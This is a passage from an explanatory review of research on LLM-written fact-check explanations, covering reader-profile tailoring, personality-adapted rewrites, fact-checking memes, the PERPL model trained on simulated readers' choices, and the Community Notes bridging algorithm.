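where *p* is the probability that a small language model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the reported scores are positive.) This is the logarithm of perplexity, and it measures how surprising the wording is. "A turbine repays its energy in three violins" would score higher than the same sentence with "years", and an invented statistic can score as well as a real one. MURSE averaged 2.97, a general summary by the same LLM 2.76, and the human-selected evidence sentences 3.40. Pang and colleagues themselves suspect that the evidence scored highest because people wrote it, which makes it harder for a model to predict.

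The penalty for overlap rests on the worry that repeating a falsehood makes it more familiar and so more believable. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* tested five formats, including one that turned every myth into a factual statement, and found that the choice of format had a limited effect. Avoiding the claim's words also makes it harder to answer the claim as worded, which is a problem for the windmill sentence because its meaning depends on the word "could".

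None of the three scores measures whether a text suits its reader, so Pang and colleagues recruited 20 people for each profile, showed them the tailored text next to the general summary, and asked which would catch their attention at first glance. For most profiles, the tailored text won on at least 60% of the rumours, while the general one usually won on no more than 30%. In the published example, about food additives, the tailored text opens with the headline "The Truth About Food Additives", addresses the reader as "Buddy" and mentions the Red Bull in his hand. The general text explains that additives can improve colour and taste and extend shelf life. The study did not measure whether anyone believed the rumours less after reading either text.

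The study also did not show anyone a text written for a profile other than their own. Young men might have liked the version for elderly women just as much, which would mean the revisions made the writing livelier and the profile contributed nothing. Preferences did vary with age and education, but men and women with otherwise similar profiles responded in much the same way.

GPT-4o rated how well the texts agreed with the evidence. The texts for each profile averaged a little over 4 out of 5, but about one text in seven got 3 or less.

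### Thirty-two personalities

In *Enhancing Debunking Effectiveness through LLM-based Personality Adaptation*, Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) build personality profiles from the Big Five, a standard psychological model with five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. They set each trait to high or low, which gives 32 profiles. They took 933 false claims from Full Fact, each with the fact-checker's short verdict, and had the model Qwen3-32B rewrite each verdict for every profile. The prompt asked for changes in tone, emotional appeal and emphasis "without altering the factual content".

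One claim was that Albert Bourla, the head of Pfizer, had said he didn't need the Covid-19 vaccine because he was healthy. Full Fact's three-sentence verdict was that the claim is a misquote from a December interview, that Bourla had said he didn't want to go ahead of more vulnerable people, and that he has since had both doses. The table shows this verdict beside the version for a reader who is extroverted, agreeable, unconscientious, emotionally stable and closed to experience.

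| Point | Full Fact | Tailored version |
|---|---|---|
| The claim misquotes Bourla | Yes | Left out |
| He wanted more vulnerable people to go first | Yes | Yes, adding "that's exactly what he did" |
| He has since had both doses | Yes | Yes |
| He has "shown full confidence in the vaccine" | No | Added |
| He did "the right thing, at the right time, for the right reason" | No | Added |

The tailored text defends Bourla's character but never states the verdict, which was that the quotation was wrong. The model was instructed to keep the facts, and those that remain may well be true, but the explanation is less faithful because it omits the most important point.

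Dell'Oglio and colleagues print all 32 versions for this claim. None uses the word "misquote", and only about half indicate in some other way that the quotation is incomplete or out of context. Of the 16 versions for antagonistic readers, 11 do so, compared with 5 of the 16 for agreeable readers. One version tells the reader that Bourla got vaccinated "just like the rest of us", though the reader may not be vaccinated. One claim is not enough to establish a pattern, but the other 932 should be checked.

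Three LLMs, rather than people, rated the persuasiveness of these texts from 1 to 7. Their instructions began "You are a character who is" and listed the traits in a reader profile. On average, all three rated the version written for that profile highest, versions for other profiles next and Full Fact's original lowest.

In Dell'Oglio and colleagues' results, rewriting seems to have mattered more than personalisation, though they take the results as evidence that personalisation works. With Llama 3 as the judge, the test statistic was 14.5 for matching versions against mismatched ones and 91.4 for mismatched versions against the original (a larger number means a clearer difference). Even versions for readers who differed in two or more traits easily beat the original. The rewriting model was given the whole fact-check, so it could add details that the short verdict lacked.

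The researchers acknowledge that LLM judges tend to prefer AI-written text, but argue that this can't distort their results because an AI wrote every personalised message. However, AI did not write Full Fact's original verdicts, so the bias could inflate the personalised messages' ratings in every comparison with them. The comparison between matching and mismatched versions is safer because AI wrote both. Even there, the same model wrote and judged the texts, so its ratings may only reflect its own assumptions about what an agreeable person likes.

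### How much the profile adds

To find out what a reader's profile contributes, researchers have to compare an explanation written for that profile with an equally well-written one for no particular reader or for a different profile. They also have to assign readers to these versions at random.

| Test | Who judged | What they judged | Untailored text | Text for someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
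| Gabriel and colleagues, helpfulness | Crowdworkers | How helpful the text was | Yes | Yes |
| Gabriel and colleagues, accuracy | 157 participants | Whether the claim was true | No | Yes, but alignment depended on the participant |
| Pang and colleagues | 20 people per profile | Which text caught their attention | Yes, without the revisions | No |
| Dell'Oglio and colleagues | Three LLMs | How persuasive the text was | Yes, human-written | Yes |

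All of these tests used only correct verdicts, and a text that appeals more to its reader would presumably still appeal more if its verdict were wrong. Developers therefore can't tell from them whether tailoring helps people separate right verdicts from wrong ones or just makes them agree more.

In a much larger experiment on political persuasion, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to made it more persuasive by less than one percentage point on average. Training models to persuade, and prompting them to fill their replies with facts and evidence, had far larger effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

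Another 2025 experiment, by Salvi and colleagues, is more favourable to personalisation. In it, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than the human opponents when it had the participant's age, gender, politics and similar details, but not clearly so without them. This is only indirect evidence that the details helped, because a significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in the other do not establish a difference between the two. The sample was also less than a fiftieth the size of the British one.

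These debates were about opinions, and readers of a fact-check may react differently. Still, if a profile adds about one point in a conversation meant to be as persuasive as possible, it probably doesn't add ten points to a fact-check explanation about wind turbines.

### Memes, video and emotional wording

Some researchers change the style of explanations for all readers instead of tailoring it to each one. *Countering Misinformation via Emotional Response Generation* (2023) describes a dataset of about 12,000 examples in which both claims and verdicts read like social media posts, some of them emotional. When a claim was written like a post, verdicts in the same style were more effective than journalistic ones. A system can match a verdict's style to the claim's without knowing anything about the reader.

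The windmill claim mostly circulates as a meme, and a meme could also correct it. *Towards AI-mediated Meme Generation for Misinformation Correction Explanation* (Altoe, Burel and colleagues, 2024) describes FactFlip, a prototype that makes such memes. It takes a false claim and its correction, finds a popular meme image whose usual device, such as irony or a pun, suits them, and writes a caption. Altoe and colleagues require short captions, partly because a long list of facts can look like an attempt to persuade and make people more resistant. The fact-checkers in Warren and colleagues' interviews wanted almost the opposite of these short captions.

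Their first user study found that people had to check that each meme matched the correction, and that some memes did not give enough context to correct anything on their own. But participants who found a meme more worth sharing were also more willing to look for further information. This suggests using a meme to draw people to an explanation, not to replace one. A caption has room for "three years or less" but hardly for the concession about poor locations.

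Pinto (2025), in *Fact-Checking News with Internet Memes*, presents MemeFact, a system that generates fact-checking memes. In a study with 110 participants, its memes were clearer, more coherent and more persuasive than human-made ones, but much less funny. In another study with 313 people, memes corrected 49.5% of false beliefs, compared with 31.8% for text explanations, and backfired in 39.6% of cases, compared with 58.2% for text.

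The backfire rates are surprisingly high, given that *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites meta-analyses in which fact-checks reduced false beliefs on average. Perhaps the measure counted very small shifts, or the texts were unusually off-putting. Pinto also posted memes in reply to misinformation on X, where 7.6% of users deleted their posts. People delete posts for other reasons too, so that figure means little without the rate for posts that got no reply. He also found that LLM judges agreed only weakly with people about the memes and rated them significantly higher, which matters for the work on personalities.

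Other experiments on format do not support a simple rule. Page Center's *Designing effective disinformation corrections* reports two experiments with memes, one on recycling and one on e-cigarettes. The results depended on what the correction said and who had spread the disinformation. Climate Matters' *Does Fact-Checking Really Work?* summarises a German experiment by Dan and Coleman in which video was most effective for people who were misinformed or uncertain.

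Emotional explanations may have their own drawback. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cites research by Martel and colleagues in which people who relied more on emotion were worse at telling true news from false. This correlation doesn't prove that emotional corrections make readers worse at judging news. But a reader who accepts a correction because it is funny or touching has learned little about how to recognise the next false claim.

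### Answering the reader's own reasons

Suppose two retired engineers of the same age and politics both share the windmill meme. One believes it because a turbine near home hardly ever turns, the other because it has a professor's name on it. A system that adapts explanations to age, education and politics would send them the same text. But the first needs to read that badly sited turbines exist and are not typical, and the second needs to read that the professor never said it. The simplest way to find out why they believe the meme is to ask them.

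Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested arguments tailored to each reader in a study published in 2024. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop persisted two months later. In a follow-up, the same researchers varied the model's instructions to find out why the conversations worked. The effect largely disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence.

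That fits the British experiment, in which facts mattered much more than profiles. In the systems described above, profiles mostly changed the tone of an explanation, while a reader's stated reasons determine which facts it should include. A developer who has to choose would probably do better to ask readers why they hold their view than to ask their age.

Conversational explanations have limits. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, they don't build lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones. Han and colleagues' readers did judge new claims better after reading correct debates, but they were tested in the same session. Conversation also takes time and requires a reader who is willing to talk, so it won't work for most people scrolling through a feed or for any moderator with a queue. And if the verdict is wrong, the system can defend it against every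 sensible objection the reader raises, which could mislead people even more than ED2D's wrong debates did.

Professionals use conversation differently. A fact-checker does not need persuading but might ask where "three years or less" comes from. A good answer would use the system's search record to name the 2009 book and the page.

### Letting readers choose

Warren and colleagues observe that people sometimes want a simple verdict and sometimes a complex one, and that it isn't always predictable when the fuller explanation will matter. A system that can't predict this can let readers choose how much to see. Fact-checks already come in parts that software could show or hide. *Designing and Evaluating Presentation Strategies for Fact-Checked Content* (2023) lists parts such as the original post, the verdict, the explanation, the sources, the organisation's credentials and a short summary.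 It also recommends offering the same content through other channels, such as chatbots.

When readers choose how much of an explanation to open, nobody has to guess who they are, and everyone can reach the same information. A fact-checker can open the sources, while a hurried reader can stop at the summary. The same person may do either on different days, which could not be predicted from their age and education.

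The drawback is that readers have to act, and many won't, just as most people in the experiment with Theta ignored the links. The version that appears first therefore still matters most. Readers may also choose badly, because they would presumably pick what feels useful, and in Warren and colleagues' experiment, finding an explanation useful did not go with better decisions.

The right amount of help also depends on what the reader is trying to achieve. *Althea* (2026) reports an experiment in which 642 people checked claims in three modes with different amounts of guidance. Its subtitle refers to a trade-off between fact-checking and "metalearning", or learning how to check claims. Readers with identical profiles could have different goals, since one may need an answer now and another may want to get better at finding answers.

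### Stereotypes, privacy and unequal information

When a prompt contains a reader's race or gender, the model has to infer what that implies. Gabriel and colleagues started with a profile of a white, conservative, uneducated man aged 30 to 49, changed one attribute at a time, and measured the style of GPT-4's explanations.

| Profile | Readability (higher is easier) | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 40.7 | 92.6 |
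| Starting point | 56.0 | 78.0 |
| Liberal | 56.0 | 77.8 |
| Black | 59.3 | 71.4 |
| Female | 51.6 | 87.8 |
| Aged 65 or over | 55.0 | 81.7 |
| Educated | 38.4 | 96.5 |

The researchers had turned to tailoring mainly to overcome partisan bias, yet changing the reader's politics barely affected the style, while changing his race made it noticeably less formal. The arguments may have changed in ways these measures of style don't capture. The researchers don't consider the loss of formality inherently harmful here, but they see it as a sign of potentially discriminatory assumptions in the model. The tone of MURSE's texts also differs by the reader's gender, averaging 0.56 for women and 0.47 for men on a scale from −1 to 1. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* reports that telling a model whether a claim is true left racial disparities intact.

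Pang and colleagues argue that common impressions of a group help somewhat in tailoring a text, although an individual member may dislike the result. This describes the tradeoff fairly but understates the downside. In *MisinfoEval*, about half of the explanations were tailored to the wrong kind of reader, and people who received one rated it below the untailored explanation.

The table also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to ask for plain language. Without a profile, GPT-4 wrote text almost as difficult as the text it wrote for educated readers. Much of the effect of tailoring for the "uneducated" reader was plainer text, which a developer can request without knowing anything about the reader.

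Gabriel and colleagues point out that platforms often don't know a user's race or gender, or may not use it, and give this as a reason to infer such attributes. But inference doesn't remove the privacy problem. People who keep their politics private haven't agreed to have them guessed, and they can't correct a guess they never see. Tailoring explanations to the user's task avoids most of this problem. Designers can assume that newsroom users want sources and that moderators want the rule and how it was broken.

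The charge of manipulation is harder to answer, because persuasion is the stated aim. The prompt that Dell'Oglio and colleagues use tells the model it is an expert in "crafting persuasive messages" for particular personalities. They warn, as do Gabriel and colleagues, that the same technique could be used for propaganda, and they call for ethical guidelines and ways to detect personalised influence campaigns. For benign uses, the usual defence is that only the style changes. The prompts in *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026), for instance, let style affect organisation, emphasis and register but forbid invented arguments and altered conclusions. This is the right rule, but a prompt with much the same rule produced the Bourla verdict, so developers also have to check the output.

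Designers could also tell readers that an explanation has been tailored to them. Gabriel and colleagues told GPT-4 not to mention the type of reader, and Dell'Oglio and colleagues told Qwen not to mention the personality traits. It is polite to leave out phrases like "as a neurotic person, you will appreciate", but a line saying that a standard version exists, with a link to it, would be easy to add. If a tailored text works only when readers don't know about the tailoring, that is a good reason not to use it.

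Even honest tailoring can leave people with different information. If antagonistic readers learn that the Bourla quotation was wrong and agreeable readers don't, the two groups will have trouble discussing the claim, and neither will know why. The fact-checker would also be harder to hold to account, since a critic who finds an error in one version can't tell who else received it. A single text that opposed groups both accept would avoid these problems, but it is difficult to write.

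A more modest solution is to require every version to include the verdict, the decisive evidence and any qualification that changes the meaning, and to let the model vary only the rest. For the windmill claim, every version would give the verdict, the payback time at a good site and the concession about poor locations. The model could then include the calculation for a retired engineer or write a shorter sentence for a teenager, and software could check each version for all three points before anyone saw it.

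## How a model learns preferences from simulated readers

The tailoring systems described so far give a general LLM a profile and rely on what the model already associates with such people. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* presents PERPL, a small model trained for the task. It takes a claim, its verdict, the evidence, an existing explanation and a persona, and rewrites the explanation for that persona without changing the verdict or the facts.

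Ideally, PERPL would be trained on explanations that readers had written to suit themselves. Most people would find writing them hard, and PERPL's developers cite psychological research suggesting that people reveal their preferences more easily by choosing between concrete options. Collecting enough choices from real people is expensive, so the developers had an LLM, Qwen3.8-27B, choose as the person described in each persona would. No human readers took part in training or testing PERPL.

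### Four versions of every explanation

The developers took claims from three collections of fact-checked claims and kept only those with a clear verdict of "supported" or "refuted", excluding ambiguous claims and those with too little evidence. They also dropped claims if they could not produce four acceptable versions of the explanation. They used 1,540 of the remaining 2,080 claims for training, 269 for tuning and 271 for testing. They gave each claim ten personas by randomly combining age, gender, education, news habits, topics of interest and three thinking styles: preference for deliberation, preference for intuition, and willingness to consider opposing evidence.

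For each claim, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an explanation in four styles:

- Direct: the verdict first, then the shortest sufficient support.
- Evidence-led: what each source found and how it bears on the claim.
- Reasoning-led: why the findings lead to the conclusion.
- Plain-language: the same content in everyday words.

A cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, checked each version against the evidence for a changed verdict, unsupported statements and overstatement. In a separate audit, it received the four versions without their labels and checked that each fitted one of the styles and differed clearly from the others. If a version failed, GPT-5.6 Sol had up to two attempts to repair it.

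### Choices that change with the order

The simulated reader received the persona, the claim, the verdict and the four unlabelled versions. It was told to choose the version that the persona would prefer to help them "understand and accept" the conclusion, or to report no preference. It did not receive the evidence, so it could detect an omission only if another version included the missing point.

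Because LLMs tend to favour texts in certain positions, the developers asked four times. They rotated the versions so that each appeared once in every position, and accepted a choice only if the same version won at least three times. The winner then had to beat the original explanation in both possible orders. They compared the three-of-four rule with three alternatives on 30 claims with three personas each:

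| Rule | Choices kept | Same choice in a further order | Pairs of personas with different choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 100% | 58.9% | 34.4% |
| Same choice in 2 of 2 orders | 64.4% | 67.2% | 31.6% |
| Same choice in 3 of 4 orders | 76.7% | 71.0% | 46.4% |
| Same choice in 4 of 4 orders | 31.1% | 82.1% | 33.3% |

When the developers asked only once, 41% of the choices changed when the options were reordered. Under the rule they adopted, 29% of the accepted choices still changed. Rotating the order stops a style from winning because of its position, but the choices can still be arbitrary.

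The last column shows how often the personas agreed. Under the adopted rule, 46% of the pairs differed, compared with the 75% expected if the personas had chosen at random. Some versions may have been better written, in which case we can learn little about a persona from its choice.

### Why opposite preferences are informative

PERPL addresses this with reciprocal pairs, each made up of two explanations of the same claim and two personas who each prefer the explanation the other rejects.

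Suppose a retired engineer likes to think things through and a student prefers quick answers. For the windmill claim, the engineer chooses a long explanation with payback times and the concession about poor locations, while the student chooses a version of two sentences. Let a reader's liking for a text be the sum of the text's general quality, *q*, and its fit with that reader, *f*ₑ for the engineer and *f*ₛ for the student. Their choices then mean that:

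*q*(long) + *f*ₑ(long) > *q*(short) + *f*ₑ(short)

*q*(short) + *f*ₛ(short) > *q*(long) + *f*ₛ(long)

Adding the two lines cancels the quality terms and leaves:

*f*ₑ(long) − *f*ₑ(short) > *f*ₛ(long) − *f*ₛ(short)

Since the engineer chose the long text and the student chose the short one, the long text must suit the engineer better than it suits the student, relative to the short one, regardless of which is better written. If both had chosen the long text, the reason might only have been that it was better. This assumes that quality counts equally for both readers and that their choices aren't noise. To reduce the noise, the developers kept a pair only if each persona preferred its own text whichever text came first.

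### Training on the pairs

PERPL starts from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, which first learns to imitate the texts that the personas chose. Its score for a text *y* is the average log-probability of the text's tokens:

*s*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*n*) · Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the model's full input (including the persona), *n* is the number of tokens, and π is the probability the model gives each token given the tokens before it. Dividing by *n* keeps length alone from lowering a text's score.

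The model then trains on the reciprocal pairs. For a given persona, *y*⁺ is the chosen text and *y*⁻ the rejected one. Training minimises the average of this loss:

*L* = −log σ(β[Δ(*y*⁺) − Δ(*y*⁻)]) − α · *s*(*y*⁺ | *x*)

- Δ(*y*) is the change in the text's score since the imitation stage, measured against a frozen copy of the model.
- σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
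- β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the two texts.
- α, also 0.1, is the weight of a term that rewards the model for making the chosen text likely. Without this term, the model could reduce the loss by making both texts less likely, as long as the rejected one fell further.

A model that ignored the persona could not bring the average of the main term below log 2, or about 0.69. It would have the same difference *d* = Δ(long) − Δ(short) for both readers, so the term would be −log σ(β*d*) for the engineer and −log σ(−β*d*) for the student. Their average is lowest when *d* = 0, where it equals log 2. To get below that, the model has to favour the long text for the engineer and the short one for the student.

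### Ranking the model's own rewrites

The best text for a reader may not match any of the four styles. In the second stage, the model therefore writes four new versions for each claim and persona, and the auditor removes any that fail on fidelity. The simulated reader compares the remaining versions, along with the model's default rewrite, two at a time and in both orders. Each text's Borda score is its average result against the others:

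*b*(*y*) = (1/(*m* − 1)) · Σ (*a*₁ + *a*₂)/2

where *m* is the number of texts, the sum runs over the other texts, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the results in the two orders (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for no preference). Among five texts, one that beats three others in both orders and splits its comparisons with the fourth scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75.

The developers choose up to two of the new texts as positive examples. Each must score above zero and beat at least one other text in both orders. If they choose two, neither may beat the other in both orders. They pair each positive example with lower-scoring texts that lost to it in both orders, then train the model again with nearly the same loss, now with β = 1.

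The score for each step was the share of rewrites that both passed a fidelity check and beat the original explanation in both orders of presentation. Imitation alone scored 77.3%. Further training on each persona's chosen text against the original lowered this to 74.5%, while training on reciprocal pairs instead raised it to 78.9%. The second stage then raised it to 83.8%. That stage increased the win rate over the original from 82.7% to 89.8%, but the share of rewrites that passed the fidelity check fell from 95.4% to 93.3%.

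### A small model against GPT-6 Astra

In the main test, PERPL and eight general LLMs each rewrote the explanations for 271 claims and ten personas per claim. Three LLMs voted on fidelity, and each also acted as the reader. The combined score again counts rewrites that pass on fidelity and beat the original in both orders. GPT-6 Astra came closest to PERPL:

| Measure | PERPL | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
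| Passed on fidelity | 95.76% | 99.08% |
| Combined score, Qwen3.8-27B as reader | 86.16% | 77.75% |
| Combined score, GPT-5.6 Luna as reader | 91.07% | 96.38% |
| Combined score, GLM-5.3-Flash as reader | 81.48% | 81.18% |
| Average combined score | 86.24% | 85.10% |

This is a strong result for such a small model, but PERPL's lead depends on Qwen3.8-27B, the model whose choices it was trained on. Without that reader, Astra leads by 88.8% to 86.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna might favour a model from its own company, which leaves GLM as the most independent reader, and with GLM the two were almost level. PERPL did better when the LLMs compared its rewrites directly with Astra's, winning more often than it lost with all three readers, although in about 31% of comparisons the answer changed when the order of the rewrites was swapped.

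About 115 of PERPL's 2,710 rewrites failed the fidelity check, compared with about 25 of Astra's. A fact-checking organisation would probably care more about the 90 additional failures than about a one-point lead in the combined score.

The developers also tested whether the persona mattered, which the evaluation of MURSE did not. The LLM readers compared two PERPL rewrites for the same claim, one written for the intended persona and one for another. Against the text for a randomly chosen persona, the intended rewrite won 49% of comparisons and lost 16%, and most of the rest depended on the order in which the texts appeared. Against the text for the least similar persona, it won 62% and lost 12%. When only wins and losses are counted, its average win rates across the three readers were 75% and 83%, respectively. PERPL's texts therefore differ by persona in ways that LLMs judge suitable, though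 people with those profiles might not agree.

### What one short sentence leaves out

One test claim was that carbon dioxide is no problem because the Earth has more than enough plant life on land and in the oceans to absorb it. For a middle-aged woman with a high preference for deliberation, PERPL wrote about 150 words. For a man under 40 with a postgraduate degree, a low preference for deliberation and a high preference for intuition, it wrote "Refuted" and added in one sentence that carbon dioxide has built up because "plants and the oceans can't absorb fossil-fuel waste fast enough".

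The short version keeps the main point but leaves out that carbon dioxide has reached record levels, and that the evidence gives no figure for how much plants and oceans could absorb. The long version uses the build-up as evidence that plants and oceans are too slow, while the short version uses their slowness to explain the build-up, which gives a reader who doubts that they are too slow no reason to believe it. Neither version names a source, and the long one refers to "the supplied evidence", which its reader has not seen.

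The short version may still be better for someone who would skip a 150-word explanation. But this persona also scores low on willingness to consider opposing evidence, so PERPL gives a reader who is unlikely to look for more information the least material for checking the verdict.

Shortening an explanation could do more damage for the claims that the developers excluded. Warren and colleagues' fact-checkers pointed out that a half-true claim needs its missing context, and a one-sentence explanation might drop that context.

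### Whether simulated readers choose as people do

The PERPL paper leaves the collection of human preferences to future work, but other researchers have compared simulated people with real ones. In the closest comparison, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four chatbots and ranked them. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each person's profile and the same conversations, and asked it to rank the chatbots as that person would. The simulation reproduced the chatbots' overall popularity almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), though it swapped the top two.

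GPT-4o did much worse on individuals, picking a person's favourite chatbot 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o also ranked the chatbot shown first at the top 33.8% of the time and the one shown last 15.0% of the time, whereas people ranked the chatbot in each position first between 23% and 29% of the time. PERPL's rotation guards against this position bias, but not against misjudging what the person likes.

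Newer models may simulate readers better than GPT-4o does. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) simulated 29 real tests of website and app designs and found only limited progress between models. GPT-4.1 matched people's most popular choice in 53% of tasks and GPT-5.2 in 65%, but the newer model was not significantly better across the study's measures. The researchers are affiliated with a company that runs such tests with people, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

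Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured something very close to what reciprocal pairs are meant to isolate. They subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer, then subtracted that person's general tendency to answer high or low, which left the person's particular reaction to the question. In a survey that asked the same people some questions twice, their earlier answers recovered 58% of the stable part of this reaction, while an LLM with a detailed profile recovered about 10%. The LLM did far better on policy questions than on the rest, so its performance may depend heavily on whether the profile contains relevant information. PERPL's profiles do include thinking styles, which plausibly affect how much explanation a person wants.

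Simulated people also vary too little. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built LLM copies of people from their answers to more than 500 questions. On new questions, the copies' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's answers, and varied less than them on 154 of 164 measures. The copies were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Ahn and colleagues reuse some of these data, so the two studies are not independent. PERPL cannot represent variation among people with the same profile because its simulated reader runs without random sampling. Two engineers with identical profiles should always make the same choice.

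Simulated readers can exaggerate the differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the answers LLMs gave on their behalf. Larger models stereotyped at least as much as a small one. None of the four models predicted individuals' answers better than a table of what people with the same demographics usually say.

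Reciprocal pairs do not protect against stereotypes, because they keep only the differences between the two simulated readers, including differences that the LLM has exaggerated. If Qwen wrongly simulates all intuitive people as wanting one-sentence explanations, the filter will select many pairs that train PERPL on the same error. The prompt includes a warning to the simulated reader that no single attribute determines a preference, but the developers did not test whether the warning works.

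Thinking styles may be especially hard to simulate. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) compared 473 adults with LLMs given profiles that included a level of cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a first intuition. The LLMs filled in personality questionnaires much as their profiles implied. But on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, between 49% and 100% of the simulated people in each run got full marks, compared with under 10% of the real ones. An LLM can therefore describe itself as someone who avoids careful analysis and still analyse carefully. Which explanation a person chooses depends partly on the tastes they would describe, which LLMs imitate fairly well, and partly on how they read, which may be harder to simulate.

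Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) used LLMs to simulate 1,571 respondents to three surveys about false claims in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, the study closest to fact-checking. The simulated answers correlated modestly with the real ones, but the LLMs linked believing a claim too closely to sharing it, gave too much weight to stated attitudes and largely ignored whom people talk to. PERPL's personas contain no information about a reader's social circle.

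Simulated people may also want a different amount of text than real people do. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had people and participants simulated by GPT-4o revise summaries for children. GPT-4o's versions averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. This is weak evidence about what readers like, because only 30 people took part and some of them just deleted sentences.

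Examples of real people's choices could make simulated readers more accurate. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs examples of a person's past judgements of texts, with that person's reasons, and accuracy in predicting the person's new judgements rose by up to 9.9 percentage points. People who often had no preference tended to be harder to predict. In every set of comparisons involving PERPL, the simulated readers reported no preference less than 3% of the time, so the tests may overstate how much real readers care which version they get.

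### A trial with real readers

To test PERPL on people, researchers would first have participants fill in the questionnaires behind its personas. Each participant would then see four explanations of each claim, unlabelled and in random order:

1. The original.
2. PERPL's rewrite for the participant's own profile.
3. PERPL's rewrite for another participant's profile.
4. A rewrite by the same small model, trained on the choices of all personas together and given no profile.

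Comparing the participant's own version with the other two rewrites would show how much the profile adds. Kirk and colleagues ran a similar comparison for chatbots. On a 100-point scale, people rated a model trained on everyone's preferences 4.3 points above the generic one, and adding individual preferences raised the rating by only another 1.5. People also favoured longer replies, so a trial of PERPL would have to separate the effect of length from the effect of how well the rewrite fits the reader.

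If the simulated results held for people, participants would prefer their own version to another participant's in about 75% of decided comparisons, and about 30 independent comparisons would probably be enough to detect this preference. If the true figure were 55%, detecting it would take about 780 comparisons. Some participants should make the same choice twice, several weeks apart, because a simulation can't be expected to predict people's choices more reliably than people repeat them.

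The trial should measure more than which explanation participants prefer, because the simulated reader was told to choose the text that would help someone accept the verdict. It should therefore include wrong verdicts with equally polished explanations, and measure whether tailoring widens the gap between how often participants follow correct verdicts and how often they follow incorrect ones. It should also include half-true claims and ask participants afterwards what the evidence did not establish, a question that readers of the one-sentence text about carbon dioxide could not answer.

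PERPL's profiles don't include the reader's job or task, so the trial would need a separate arm for professional fact-checkers, with both details added to the profiles.

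## How one explanation can satisfy readers who disagree

The alternative to tailoring explanations is a single public text that opposed groups all find helpful. Bridging means choosing the text that people who usually disagree all rate well, even if another text has more approval overall.

The best-studied example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes with sources for posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note combines a verdict and its explanation in at most 280 characters, not counting links. X shows it under the post only if it passes a bridging test. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which the company introduced to replace its reliance on fact-checking organisations.

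### The rating model

The software converts the three ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, then looks for the set of numbers that best predicts them. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula for the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

*r* = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

- μ is the general mean, which reflects how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful.
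- *i*ᵤ is the rater term, which is higher for generous raters.
- *i*ₙ is the note term, which is higher for notes that people rate well whatever their viewpoint.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoint scores of the rater and the note. Their product raises the prediction when both have the same sign and lowers it when they differ.

The software is not given raters' politics and infers their viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) checks the result against political positions estimated from the politicians each account follows. In all 13 countries studied, the viewpoint score captured the main political divide. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a score below zero, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democrats had a score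 above zero.

Suppose two people write notes for the windmill post. The partisan note reads, "Another fossil-fuel lie. Turbines repay their energy in no time." The bridging note reads, "A turbine at a good site can repay the energy used to build it in three years or less. One in a poor location may never do so." Let the general mean be 0.2. A left-leaning rater has a viewpoint score of −0.8 and a rater term of 0.1, and a right-leaning rater has a viewpoint score of 0.8 and a rater term of 0.

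| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Note term | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Note's viewpoint score | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Left-leaning rater's predicted rating | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.90 | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.04 = 0.79 |
| Right-leaning rater's predicted rating | 0.2 + 0 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0.00 | 0.2 + 0 + 0.45 − 0.04 = 0.61 |
| Average with nine left-leaning raters and one right-leaning | 0.81 | 0.77 |

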